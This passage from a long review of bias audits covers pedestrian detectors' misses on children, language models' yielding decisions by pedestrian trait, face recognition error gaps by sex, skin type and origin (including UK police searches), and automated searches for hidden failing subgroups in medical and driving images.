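All these tests exclude people who are too small to label, and this affects children more than adults. A person's height in the image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance. If an adult 1.75 metres tall just meets the 50-pixel minimum at 60 metres, a child 1.15 metres tall meets it only within about 39 metres. Between those distances, the test includes the adult but excludes a child standing beside them, so it doesn't measure how much harder that child is to detect.

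Excluding hidden people probably makes the results look better too. Drivers worry about children stepping out between parked cars, but Li and colleagues' rules would leave out such a child until most of the child's body was visible.

The researchers also scored each photograph separately. Brandão notes that a moving car that misses a person at first may detect them as it comes closer, but scores for single images can't show whether a detector would keep missing the same children.

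The results also don't apply directly to cars on sale. In the press release, Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, says "we can be quite sure" that manufacturers' software has the same biases, because manufacturers usually build on the same open-source systems. She also says they don't release details of their software, which makes her claim hard to check. A shared design gives some reason for concern, but manufacturers may use different training images and sensors. Brandão expects the bias in real crashes to differ from what he measured, partly because of the sensors.

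None of these studies labelled pedestrians by disability. The results for children show that widely used detectors can have a large, consistent gap that isn't noticeable in the average, but children's miss rates can't be used to estimate those for wheelchair users.

### From detecting people to stopping for them

Detecting a pedestrian helps only if the car then responds. Some researchers propose using general-purpose language models to make driving decisions, because these models contain a lot of information about unusual situations. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models' decisions to stop depend on who is crossing. They cite US field studies in which Black pedestrians waited about 32 percent longer than white pedestrians for drivers to stop.

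To test models that read only text, the researchers converted photographs of people about to cross the street into 3,157 written scenes and removed any mention of the person's sex. They then added one personal detail at a time, such as "wheelchair user", "blind" or "elderly", and asked the models whether the car should stop. Everything else in the scene stayed the same, so distance and lighting can't explain any difference in the answers.

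Llama-3.1, Mistral and GPT-4o nearly always stopped. Qwen-3, a small open model, had a median stopping rate of about 70 percent and varied much more. All four models stopped less often when the text described the pedestrian as paralysed. Qwen-3 stopped in only 10 percent of those scenes. Llama-3.1 stopped in 95 percent of them, compared with at least 99.6 percent for every other disability label.

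This may reflect prejudice, but it may also result from how the scenes are worded. They describe someone starting to cross, which fits badly with the word "paralysed" if the text doesn't mention a wheelchair, so a model might predict that the person won't move. Either way, a car that followed Qwen-3's answer would have driven on towards someone described as trying to cross.

Some of the effect may also come from adding any detail at all. Qwen-3 stopped in 92 percent of scenes that didn't mention sex, but in 61 percent when the pedestrian was female. Mistral, by contrast, stopped less often when the text left sex out.

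Models that read images are harder to test because no two street photographs differ only in who is crossing. The researchers used 23,812 images with a single labelled pedestrian and asked each model whether the person intended to cross and whether the car had to stop for them to cross safely. If the model answered yes to both, they asked separately whether the car should stop and what the person's age, sex, skin tone and other traits were.

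The median stopping rates ranged from 1 percent for LLaVA-NeXT to 30 percent for Qwen-3-VL, even though the models had just answered that stopping was necessary. That inconsistency seems more serious than the differences between groups. Qwen-3-VL stopped for 35 percent of the people it classified as women and 28 percent of those it classified as men. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7 percent of those it classified as "fair white" and none of those it classified as very dark.

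These groups are based on the models' own guesses, and Yoldas and colleagues acknowledge that the surroundings may influence the results. For example, if a model guesses that someone is a woman more often in bright, uncluttered pictures, the gap between women and men may come from the pictures. All the models except GPT-4o were small, with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters, and none of the models tested was controlling a vehicle. The researchers couldn't run the image test on GPT-4o because it refused to guess people's sex, ethnicity and other traits.

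## Audits of face recognition by skin type, sex and age

Outsiders have audited commercial face software for longer than any other kind of machine perception, largely because they can access it. Several companies sold face analysis as an online service, so anyone with an account could send photographs and check the answers. Governments also hold millions of portraits with records of each person's age, sex and birthplace, and their laboratories can run a company's software on them. Carmakers don't offer their pedestrian detectors this way, so researchers have mostly tested detectors built for research.

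### Three tasks and two kinds of error

News reports use "face recognition" for three tasks. Sex classification labels a single photograph "male" or "female". Verification compares two photographs to check whether they show the same person, for example when someone unlocks a phone. Identification takes one photograph, called the probe, and searches a gallery of other photographs for the same person.

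Programs for verification and identification turn each face into a list of numbers and calculate how similar two lists are. If the similarity score reaches a threshold, the program declares a match. It can make two kinds of error:

- A false match links photographs of two different people. The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that produce one.
- A false non-match fails to link two photographs of the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that produce one.

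Raising the threshold reduces false matches and increases false non-matches. Someone whose phone fails to recognise them can usually try again, but a false match in a police search can lead to an arrest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant. Police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant.

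### Gender Shades

The best-known audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested sex classification. The researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and the members' skin ranged from very light to very dark. A dermatologist assigned each person a type on the Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers split the six types into a lighter and a darker half. In April and May 2017 they sent the portraits to products from Microsoft and IBM and to Face++, a Chinese company's face analysis service. The table shows how often each product got the person's sex wrong.

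| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

IBM's product made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men but did only moderately better on darker-skinned women than a coin toss, which would have an error rate of 50 percent. In Microsoft's results, the combination of sex and skin type mattered beyond their separate effects, which would add up to an error rate of 1.7 + 6.0 = 7.7 percent for darker-skinned women. The actual rate was 20.8 percent.

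Even the overall error rates are higher than they would have been on an older test set. Darker-skinned women make up 21.3 percent of the parliamentarians but only 4.4 percent of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark from 2015. If the test set had IJB-A's mix of people and each product's error rate within each group stayed the same, Microsoft's overall error rate would fall from 6.3 to 2.2 percent and IBM's from 12.1 to 5.1 percent.

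Picture quality is unlikely to explain the gap, although the African portraits did have lower resolution and more varied poses on average. To test this, Buolamwini and Gebru checked the 437 South African members separately, because their portraits were consistent and included both lighter and darker people. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker women in this group and nobody else. The group included only about 27 lighter women, but even the 95 percent upper bound on their error rate is about 10.5 percent. Skin colour itself may not be the cause either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that it may go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training images.

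### The same products a year later

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is a product's error rate on its worst group minus its error rate on its best.

| Product | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
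| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 points |

All three companies from the first audit had released new versions, and accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women. Microsoft's error rate for them fell by about 19 points. They make up about a fifth of the test set, so this accounts for roughly 4 of the 5.7 points by which Microsoft's overall error rate fell. On a test set with IJB-A's mix of people, the same improvement for darker-skinned women would have lowered the overall error rate by less than one point.

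Publishing the results probably helped improve the systems. The auditors sent the companies their findings in December 2017, two months before naming them in public, and IBM released a new version 66 days after the audit. But nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the named companies improved faster. IBM also told MIT News that it had been developing its new model for eight or nine months and that the model wasn't specifically a response to the paper.

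In its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0 percent. IBM counted only answers in which the program was at least 99 percent confident, whereas the auditors counted whichever label scored higher. IBM's figure is relevant to a customer who discards every less confident answer, but that customer would also need to know how many darker women get no answer. The re-audit has a similar weakness, because it left out any portrait in which a program found no face.

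### A tiny average in 50 groups

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested whether software can tell one person from another. They complain that critics of face recognition often cite *Gender Shades* as if it had tested this, when it had not. The researchers work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to which developers submit their algorithms for testing. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, taken from police mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

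False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In verification, false match rates were highest among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest among Eastern Europeans. False matches were two to five times as common among women as among men, and were also more common among children and the elderly. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training images affect these rates.

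Which groups had more false non-matches depended on the photographs. In American mugshots, Black people had the lowest rate. In the lower-quality photographs from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page with results updated in March 2025, explains that underexposing dark skin or aiming a camera badly at very short or tall people can cause false non-matches. False matches happen even in excellent photographs, mainly because the two faces are similar.

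The 2025 results give each algorithm one threshold, set so that its overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000. NIST then compares the rates for 50 groups, made up of five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. Suppose each group contributes equally to the average. One group's rate could then be as high as 50 times the average, or 150 in 100,000, if all the others had no false matches. In a less extreme invented case, 45 groups have a rate of 1 in 100,000 and five have a rate of 21 in 100,000. The average is still 3 in 100,000:

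(45 × 1 + 5 × 21) / 50 = 3

Both rates are low for a single comparison, but the chance of a false match grows when a program searches a gallery. Suppose a program compares one person's picture with pictures of 10,000 other people from the same group, and the comparisons are independent. With a rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one false match is about 10 percent. With a rate of 21 in 100,000, it is about 88 percent. Some search programs don't use simple one-to-one comparisons, though, and in 2019 a few, including algorithms from NEC and the French company Idemia, had no detectable differences in false matches between groups.

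The choice of pairs also affects the average. Grother and colleagues cite a US government study in which pairing people by age, sex and race produced about 100 times as many false matches as pairing them at random. Random pairs include many easy ones, such as a young man and an old woman, so a low false match rate on them is weak evidence that a program can distinguish two young women from the same region. NIST's 2025 comparisons use people of the same sex, age group and region.

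Grother and colleagues also do not average their results over algorithms, because an operator normally uses only one. The headline figure on skin tone in pedestrian detection, which has since been revised, was averaged over algorithms.

### British police searches

The clearest results for a product in use come from Britain. Police there use Cognitec software to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory tested this software for the government in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), using photographs of 401 volunteers recruited through acting agencies and the police cadets. The laboratory had already used these photographs to test NEC software for two police forces, in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023). The gallery held about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers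 of Asian, Black and White women and men.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people in the gallery, or 99.9 percent. The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people who weren't in it and counted how often the software returned someone anyway. The table shows both results at five thresholds.

| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person returned, all searches | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
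|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the software finds 99 percent of the people it should and returns a wrong person in 2.7 percent of the other searches. The rate of wrong matches for Black women is 9.9 percent, but only 60 Black women took part, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 15 percent. The gap between Black women and White people is certainly large, but its ratio is very uncertain because the White rate of 0.04 percent probably comes from a single false match.

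At the strictest threshold, 0.90, the software makes no false matches, but it fails to return 17 percent of the Black men who are in the gallery and 1 percent of the Asian men. Reporting only false matches would hide this difference.

In a police search, a false match harms the person in the gallery whom the software wrongly returns, so the laboratory also examined who those people were. It weighted the searches to match the ethnicity and sex of people arrested in England and Wales, and used a threshold of 0.70. Black women accounted for 1 percent of the weighted searches but 9 percent of the top-ranked wrong candidates. For Asian men the figures were 7 and 27 percent, and for White men 69 and 29 percent. These shares depend heavily on whom the police search for. When every group was equally common among the searches, Black women made up 37 percent of the wrong candidates. The real database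 isn't balanced like the test gallery, so the actual shares will differ from these.

### The government's response

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025), published with the test results in December, acknowledges that the software is more likely to return wrong candidates from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It also states that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches where that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps in false matches between groups are large. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test gallery, which gives the software many more chances to return a lookalike.

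Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police forces successfully argued against a stricter, more accurate setting because it gave them fewer potential suspects. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the data protection regulator's deputy commissioner calls it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator about the bias earlier, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police.

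The Home Office's main defence is that people check the results. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigator reviews any match, and neither may treat a match as evidence. These checks could prevent many wrongful arrests, but the laboratory didn't test them. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and the inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, the inspectorate found that some investigators didn't know a match wasn't evidence, and some acted on a match without first looking for enough other evidence.

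The government has also bought new software from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that it made no errors for any group over a wide range of thresholds on the same photographs. This large improvement shows that the old gaps weren't inevitable, but it doesn't prove that no gaps remain. With no false matches among 60 Black women, the 95 percent upper bound on the false match rate is 4.9 percent if we count each woman once, or about 0.5 percent if we treat all of their roughly 590 searches as independent. Gaps also reappeared outside that range of thresholds. At a very strict threshold, the software found 95.3 percent of Black men and 90.2 percent of Black women.

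### Old software and clear photographs

Industry representatives argue that audits like these make the technology look worse than it is. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* points out that NIST tests anything developers submit, including early prototypes that are less likely to reach the market. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the version of Cognitec's software that British police used dates from 2020 and that the company has updated it several times since.

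Both points are correct, but the second weakens the first. A national police system was still running five-year-old software in 2025, so results for the best current algorithm are a poor guide to the systems used on people. In slides covering results up to 2026, NIST similarly reports broad and lasting gains in accuracy but lists the use of old algorithms as a risk.

The association also blames most errors on image quality, such as bad lighting or an awkward pose. This explanation fits the evidence on false non-matches much better than that on false matches, whose rates differ between groups even in good portraits. Critics can also cite image quality to question the British test, which used sharp photographs with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Police often search with stills from security cameras, and the inspectors found users uploading blurred images and images with several faces. The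 perfect result for Idemia's software may not hold for pictures like these, and the best threshold may change too.

### From faces to pedestrians

The hundredfold differences between groups in NIST's tests are in false matches, which a pedestrian detector can't make because it doesn't compare one person with another. Those differences therefore don't measure how often a car misses wheelchair users. The closest equivalent of a missed pedestrian is a face that the software fails to find, which these audits mostly leave out or count as a failed search. False non-matches are a looser parallel. They differ much less between groups, and poor images make them more common, which is a concern for cars driving at night.

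The audit methods carry over better to pedestrian detectors. In the British results, changing the threshold removed one gap and opened another, so an audit should report both kinds of error at the threshold in use. For a pedestrian detector, these are each group's miss rate and the overall number of false alarms.

The biggest practical difference between auditing face recognition and auditing a production car is access, since outside auditors of a car need either the manufacturer's cooperation or a test track. The face audits also grouped people only by sex, age, and skin type or origin, so they provide no evidence about disability.

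## Searches for failing groups that nobody has labelled

All the tests so far compared groups chosen in advance, such as children, women or wheelchair users. A system can also fail on a group that nobody has thought of, and the labels in the test data will not reveal that failure. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. The term means that the data contain unlabelled groups on which performance differs. Hidden stratification is common in medicine because one label, such as "lung cancer", covers tumours that look different and carry different risks.

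The researchers tried three ways to find such groups: adding finer labels, looking through a program's errors, and having a computer sort the images into clusters.

### Adding finer labels

In a method called schema completion, an expert lists the subtypes that might matter and labels them in the test images. A radiologist did this for 643 hip fractures. An existing program missed 1.9 percent of them overall, but about 10 percent of the 38 subtle fractures and 9 percent of the 81 in the neck of the thigh bone. The 10 percent figure is based on only about four missed fractures, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

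A program can do worse on a common group than on a rare one. The researchers also trained a program on X-rays of limbs that were labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". They scored it by AUC, which is the chance that a program rates a random abnormal image as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect program gets 1. The AUC was 0.91 overall. It was 0.98 for images showing metal hardware, which made up 11 percent of the abnormal class, and 0.76 for worn joints, which made up 43 percent. Worn joints are hard to see, and the original labels had marked only 60 percent of them as abnormal.

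This method finds only the groups on the expert's list. A new treatment or disease can also make the list out of date.

### Looking through the errors

Error auditing starts from a program's mistakes. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a program trained on a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays to recognise 14 conditions, including collapsed lungs. Many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to let out trapped air. The radiologist then labelled every X-ray of a collapsed lung in the test set by whether it showed a drain.

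| Collapsed lungs | Share | AUC | Positive answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 60% |
| All | 100% | 0.87 | not reported |

The drain is a spurious correlate, a feature that is correlated with the right answer in the training data but isn't what the program should recognise. Doctors insert it after diagnosing the collapsed lung, so a program that looks for drains is partly detecting an earlier diagnosis. Patients without a drain need the program most, because a collapsed lung can kill but is usually harmless once treated.

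The overall score would hide even a complete failure on these patients. If the program ranks both groups against the same healthy images, the overall AUC is the average of the two groups' scores, weighted by their shares. With mere guessing on untreated patients, it would still be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.85. (By the same formula the published group scores give 0.91 rather than 0.87, so they probably don't all use the same comparison images.)

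An auditor notices a failing group most easily when it makes up a large share of the errors. In the hypothetical test of a million pedestrians, 80 of the 100 people missed were wheelchair users, so an auditor who looked at ten of the missed people would expect to see about eight wheelchair users. If the detector had missed 10,000 people, including the same 80, fewer than one in a hundred of them would be wheelchair users, and the auditor could easily overlook the group. Real cases can fall between these two. In Li and colleagues' pedestrian test, children were 2.9 percent of the people but 11 percent of those that Faster R-CNN missed. An auditor would notice this only by comparing the errors with the whole dataset.

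### Sorting images into clusters

To reduce doctors' work, the researchers also used k-means, a standard clustering method. As in face recognition, a neural network first turns each image into a list of numbers. K-means assigns each image to the nearest of a few centres, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats both steps. The researchers then compared error rates across the clusters.

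Among the images of collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 84 percent of the low-error cluster and 17 percent of the high-error one. A doctor comparing the two clusters would probably notice the difference. The method failed on the limb X-rays, where metal hardware appeared in 29 percent of the images in one cluster and 26 percent in the other.

Over all their experiments, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report performance differences of up to 20 percent on clinically important groups. They found them under four conditions, which often occurred together:

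- The group is rare.
- Its labels are often wrong.
- The signs that identify the condition are subtle.
- The other cases contain a spurious correlate that this group lacks.

Wheelchair users in street images meet the first condition, and arguably the second, since datasets disagree on whether they are pedestrians.

### How Domino works

Slice discovery is the automated search for groups on which a model does badly, without being given group labels in advance. One of the best-known methods is Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which has three steps.

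First, it computes such a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each image. For ordinary photographs it uses CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, which gives similar embeddings to an image and a phrase that matches it.

Second, it sorts the images into clusters by both content and errors. Each cluster has a typical embedding, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of answers from the model under test. The program scores how well an image fits a cluster as follows:

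P(cluster) × P(embedding | cluster) × [P(true label | cluster) × P(model's answer | cluster)]^γ

The method alternates between assigning images to clusters and updating the clusters until the overall fit stops improving. The number γ sets how much errors count compared with content. Suppose clusters A and B are equally large and contain only pedestrians, and the detector misses 90 percent of those in A and 10 percent of those in B. A new image shows a missed pedestrian, and its content fits B 20 times better. With γ = 1, the miss favours A by 9 to 1, so the image goes mainly to B. With γ = 2, the miss favours A by 81 to 1, so the image goes mainly to A. A high γ therefore produces clusters with extreme error rates, but the images in them may have little in common.

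Third, it describes each cluster. It averages the embeddings in the cluster, subtracts the average for the most common class there, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder. If a cluster contains mostly birds, the subtraction removes what all birds share and leaves what is unusual about the birds in that cluster.

Researchers tested Domino on 1,235 cases they had created, each with a known group on which the model did badly. The models classified photographs, chest X-rays or recordings of brain activity. Domino found the group in 36 percent of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the first phrase it suggested named the group correctly in 35 to 41 percent of cases, depending on why the model failed.

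Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the groups, even though every case contained one. When a spurious correlate caused the failures in photographs, its clustering did worse than simply sorting images by their true label and the model's answer. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can give developers a false sense of security, and advise them to keep running ordinary tests on well-labelled, representative data.

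### Comparing clusters with age and sex

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether clusters reveal failures that the usual splits by age and sex miss. It used a simpler version of Domino that doesn't need the true labels, so a hospital could run it on new patients before anyone has confirmed their diagnoses.

Researchers added two marks to chest X-rays: a hospital tag in the corner and bright vertical lines. When the link between the marks and the disease was strongest, each mark appeared in 80 percent of the training images with the disease and 20 percent of those without. The program trained on them learned to rely on the marks. In the test images, both marks were equally common with and without the disease. Splitting the test results by the lines alone showed a gap in accuracy but missed a much larger one due to the tags.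 A search that grouped the images into clusters, without labels for either mark, largely recovered the accuracy for all four combinations of the two marks.

The researchers then used unaltered images. One program checked 22,281 chest X-rays for enlarged hearts, and another checked 68,496 pictures of skin lesions for cancer. In the X-rays, accuracy was around 90 percent in most clusters but below 60 percent in some. No group defined by a recorded attribute, such as age or sex, had accuracy that low. Among the skin lesions, the search found a cluster of 721 harmless lesions and 17 cancers on which the program was only 5 percent accurate. It must have wrongly flagged at least 680 of the harmless lesions as cancer. The cluster was about 1 percent of the test set, so classifying all of it correctly would have raised overall accuracy by only about one point.

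A follow-up, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), gives more detail on the X-rays. The table shows some of its results. The researchers named each cluster by summarising what was unusually common in it.

| Group | Accuracy | Enlarged hearts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 87% | 53% |
| Men | 88% | 52% |
| Women | 87% | 54% |
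| Under 60 | 91% | 49% |
| Over 60 | 84% | 55% |
| Cluster: men with high body mass index | 89% | 90% |
| Cluster: tubes and other support devices | 91% | 85% |
| Cluster: pacemakers, images the program calls positive | 76% | 23% |
| Cluster: images the program calls positive | 61% | 2% |

The program's accuracy is above average for the cluster of men with a high body mass index, but it misses 90 percent of the enlarged hearts in that cluster. Few of these men have the condition, so the program classifies most of them correctly by calling them healthy.

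Some of these gaps are less informative than they look, because the search uses the program's own answers to form the clusters. In the last cluster, the program called almost every image positive, and about 61 percent of the patients did have an enlarged heart, so its 61 percent accuracy there is mostly the share of positive answers that were right. The researchers found no recorded feature of the patients or images that explained this cluster. A doctor therefore couldn't recognise such a patient, though the software could still flag the image.

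### Unstable clusters and misleading descriptions

A cluster's description can fit many people who aren't in the cluster. In the 2026 study, one search produced a cluster described as "older patients", in which the program missed 83 percent of enlarged hearts. The researchers suggest that doctors assess patients with such characteristics by hand. But among all patients over 60, the program missed 55 percent, barely more than the 53 percent it missed overall, so age alone doesn't identify the patients the program fails.

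The clusters also depend on the network that produces the embeddings. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images, the gaps were about as large but the groups changed. Four of the 15 clusters were linked to lung disease, compared with none before, and the link to body mass index disappeared. Both sets of clusters may reflect real weaknesses, but neither is a complete list of them. However, Bissoto and colleagues found consistent gaps in 2025 when they repeated the search with different random starting points, which is some evidence that the gaps aren't accidents of one run.

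In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can draw correct conclusions from clusters. They showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs on which a network had often failed to recognise an object, such as a giraffe or skis. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were errors chosen at random. For each set, the students described the group on which they thought the network failed. The researchers then collected other photographs that fitted each description. They counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object.

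| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. Three students described each set, and for the two search methods all three gave the same description only 25 percent of the time. Descriptions of these methods' clusters were correct 61 percent of the time overall and 60 percent of the time when they fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures, so a description that fitted most of the pictures was no more likely to be correct.

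That result follows from how the search selects images. Suppose a detector misses 5 percent of all pedestrians and also 5 percent of the 1,000 pedestrians carrying umbrellas. The search may put the 50 missed umbrella carriers into one cluster. Someone who sees 20 of them will probably conclude that the detector usually misses people with umbrellas, although it found the other 950.

A group picked out after the fact as the worst needs a fresh test, in this case on new images of everyone who fits the description. With that test, disagreement between viewers does little harm because it gives the evaluator more hypotheses to test. The evaluator also needs to check the labels. In *VISLIX* (2025), experts reviewing clusters from a car detector found that some apparent false alarms were real cars that the annotators had missed.

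### Searches in driving images

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of attributes to avoid clusters that nobody can interpret. CLIP labels each pedestrian with attributes such as apparent age, sex, skin colour and clothing colour. A second program then searches for the attributes, alone or in pairs, with the highest miss rates.

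CLIP makes many mistakes on street images. In a manual check, only 42 to 69 percent of the people it labelled "young" were young, depending on the dataset. Like human annotators' mistakes, these usually shrink the measured gap, but the researchers can partly correct for them. Write a for the miss rate among people CLIP puts in the group and b for the rate among everyone else. Let p be the fraction of the first set who really belong to the group, and q the fraction of the second set who really don't. The group's true miss rate is then

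(a × q − b × (1 − p)) / (p + q − 1)

Suppose a detector misses 40 percent of children and 10 percent of adults, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.95. The measured rates are 25 percent for people labelled as children and 11.5 percent for the rest. The formula gives (0.25 × 0.95 − 0.115 × 0.5) / 0.45 = 0.40, the true rate for children. The formula relies on CLIP's mistakes being unrelated to the detector's, and the researchers found that this isn't always so. For instance, both may get a blurred child wrong.

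They checked the method on 202,599 celebrity portraits whose attributes people had already labelled. A general image classifier recognised a person in 94.4 percent of the portraits but failed on 69 percent of the 2,947 women wearing hats, probably because it often classified the hat instead. Using CLIP's labels alone, they estimated that failure rate at 38 percent, and the correction raised the estimate to 61 percent.

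The researchers then tested programs trained on driving images, leaving out pedestrians who appeared very small. A Faster R-CNN detector missed about 6 percent of pedestrians in BDD100K overall, but an estimated 22 percent in a group that made up 14 percent of the pedestrians. A different program missed 1.5 percent of pedestrians in Cityscapes overall, but an estimated 10 percent in a group that made up 9 percent. For both programs, the groups with high miss rates often involved skin colour, clothing colour or partly hidden people.

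Engineers can act on the results of this approach, but it brings back the original problem because it searches only attributes that somebody has listed. The list of generated attributes didn't include disability. *CB-SLICE* (2026) explains errors through named concepts that a model has learned, which ties the explanation more closely to the model's reasoning, but somebody still has to supply the concepts.

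A language model can help write the list. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used one to suggest situations where an object detector might fail, drawing on general knowledge and on descriptions of the test images. A second model, which takes both images and text as input, rated how well each object fitted each suggestion. The program kept a suggestion only if errors became more common as the fit improved.

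The researchers tested this on more than 12,000 images, including 3,769 driving images, in which experts had identified 21 kinds of detection failure. The search produced 102 suggestions. By another language model's assessment, 74 percent of them matched a known failure, and together they covered 90 percent of the known failures. Examples include bicycles partly hidden by a person and rubbish containers that look like lorries. General knowledge contributed much more than the image descriptions. Ranking objects with suggestions from general knowledge alone gave a precision of 62 percent, compared with 21 percent from image descriptions alone and 73 percent from both together.

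A language model can suggest wheelchair users as a group to test even if the dataset contains hardly any, which is encouraging for rare groups. But testing a group still requires enough examples of it. The program's results for cars largely hidden by trees were inconclusive because the images contained too few of them.

### Groups that are absent from the data

No search can measure a detector's failures on people who don't appear in the test images, or on people whom the benchmark leaves out of its score, as nuScenes does with wheelchair users.

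One way to search for failing groups is to test models on generated images. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) used text-to-image models to test classifiers on rare combinations of features. *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline* (2023) extended this to detectors, with one object in the centre of each image. In *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024) generated street scenes with several cars, controlling each car's position, angle, colour and size.

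They made nine versions of each of 1,200 scenes to separate recurring failures from those caused by one odd picture. In one example, a small YOLO detector gave a blue car partly hidden by another car a 32 percent probability of being a car. When the other car covered slightly more of it, the probability fell to zero. Finding two real photographs that differ only in this way would be nearly impossible.

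Generated scenes can also reveal failing groups that nobody would think to list by type of person or object. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) painted thousands of strange objects into real street photographs and tested detectors that search for whatever a user describes in words. When told to look for an "object", the best detector, Grounding DINO, missed 14 percent of real objects and 16 percent of generated ones. It missed 54 percent of the generated objects when told to look for "something on the street". Some scenes caused repeated misses whichever object the researchers put there, while most caused none. An object's location affected detection more than its type did.

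The result suggests that evaluators should look for places where detectors fail as well as groups they fail on. It doesn't show that detectors detect all people equally well in a given spot, because the researchers painted in objects rather than pedestrians.

Homeyer and colleagues argue that synthetic images can't replace real ones in a test set because they rest on simplified models of how real images vary. This objection is especially serious for absent groups. Boreiko and colleagues expect their method to work for other objects that are well represented in the image generator's training data, but a generator trained on few images of wheelchair users may draw them badly or always in the same kind of chair. A detector's errors on those pictures might then result from how they were drawn. Generated images can still help identify which groups to test, but measuring the miss rate on the street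 requires real images of those people.

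## Training experiments on why gaps arise and how they close

To learn why a detector fails on a particular group and how to fix it, researchers train networks on the same pictures in different ways and compare their accuracy on each group.

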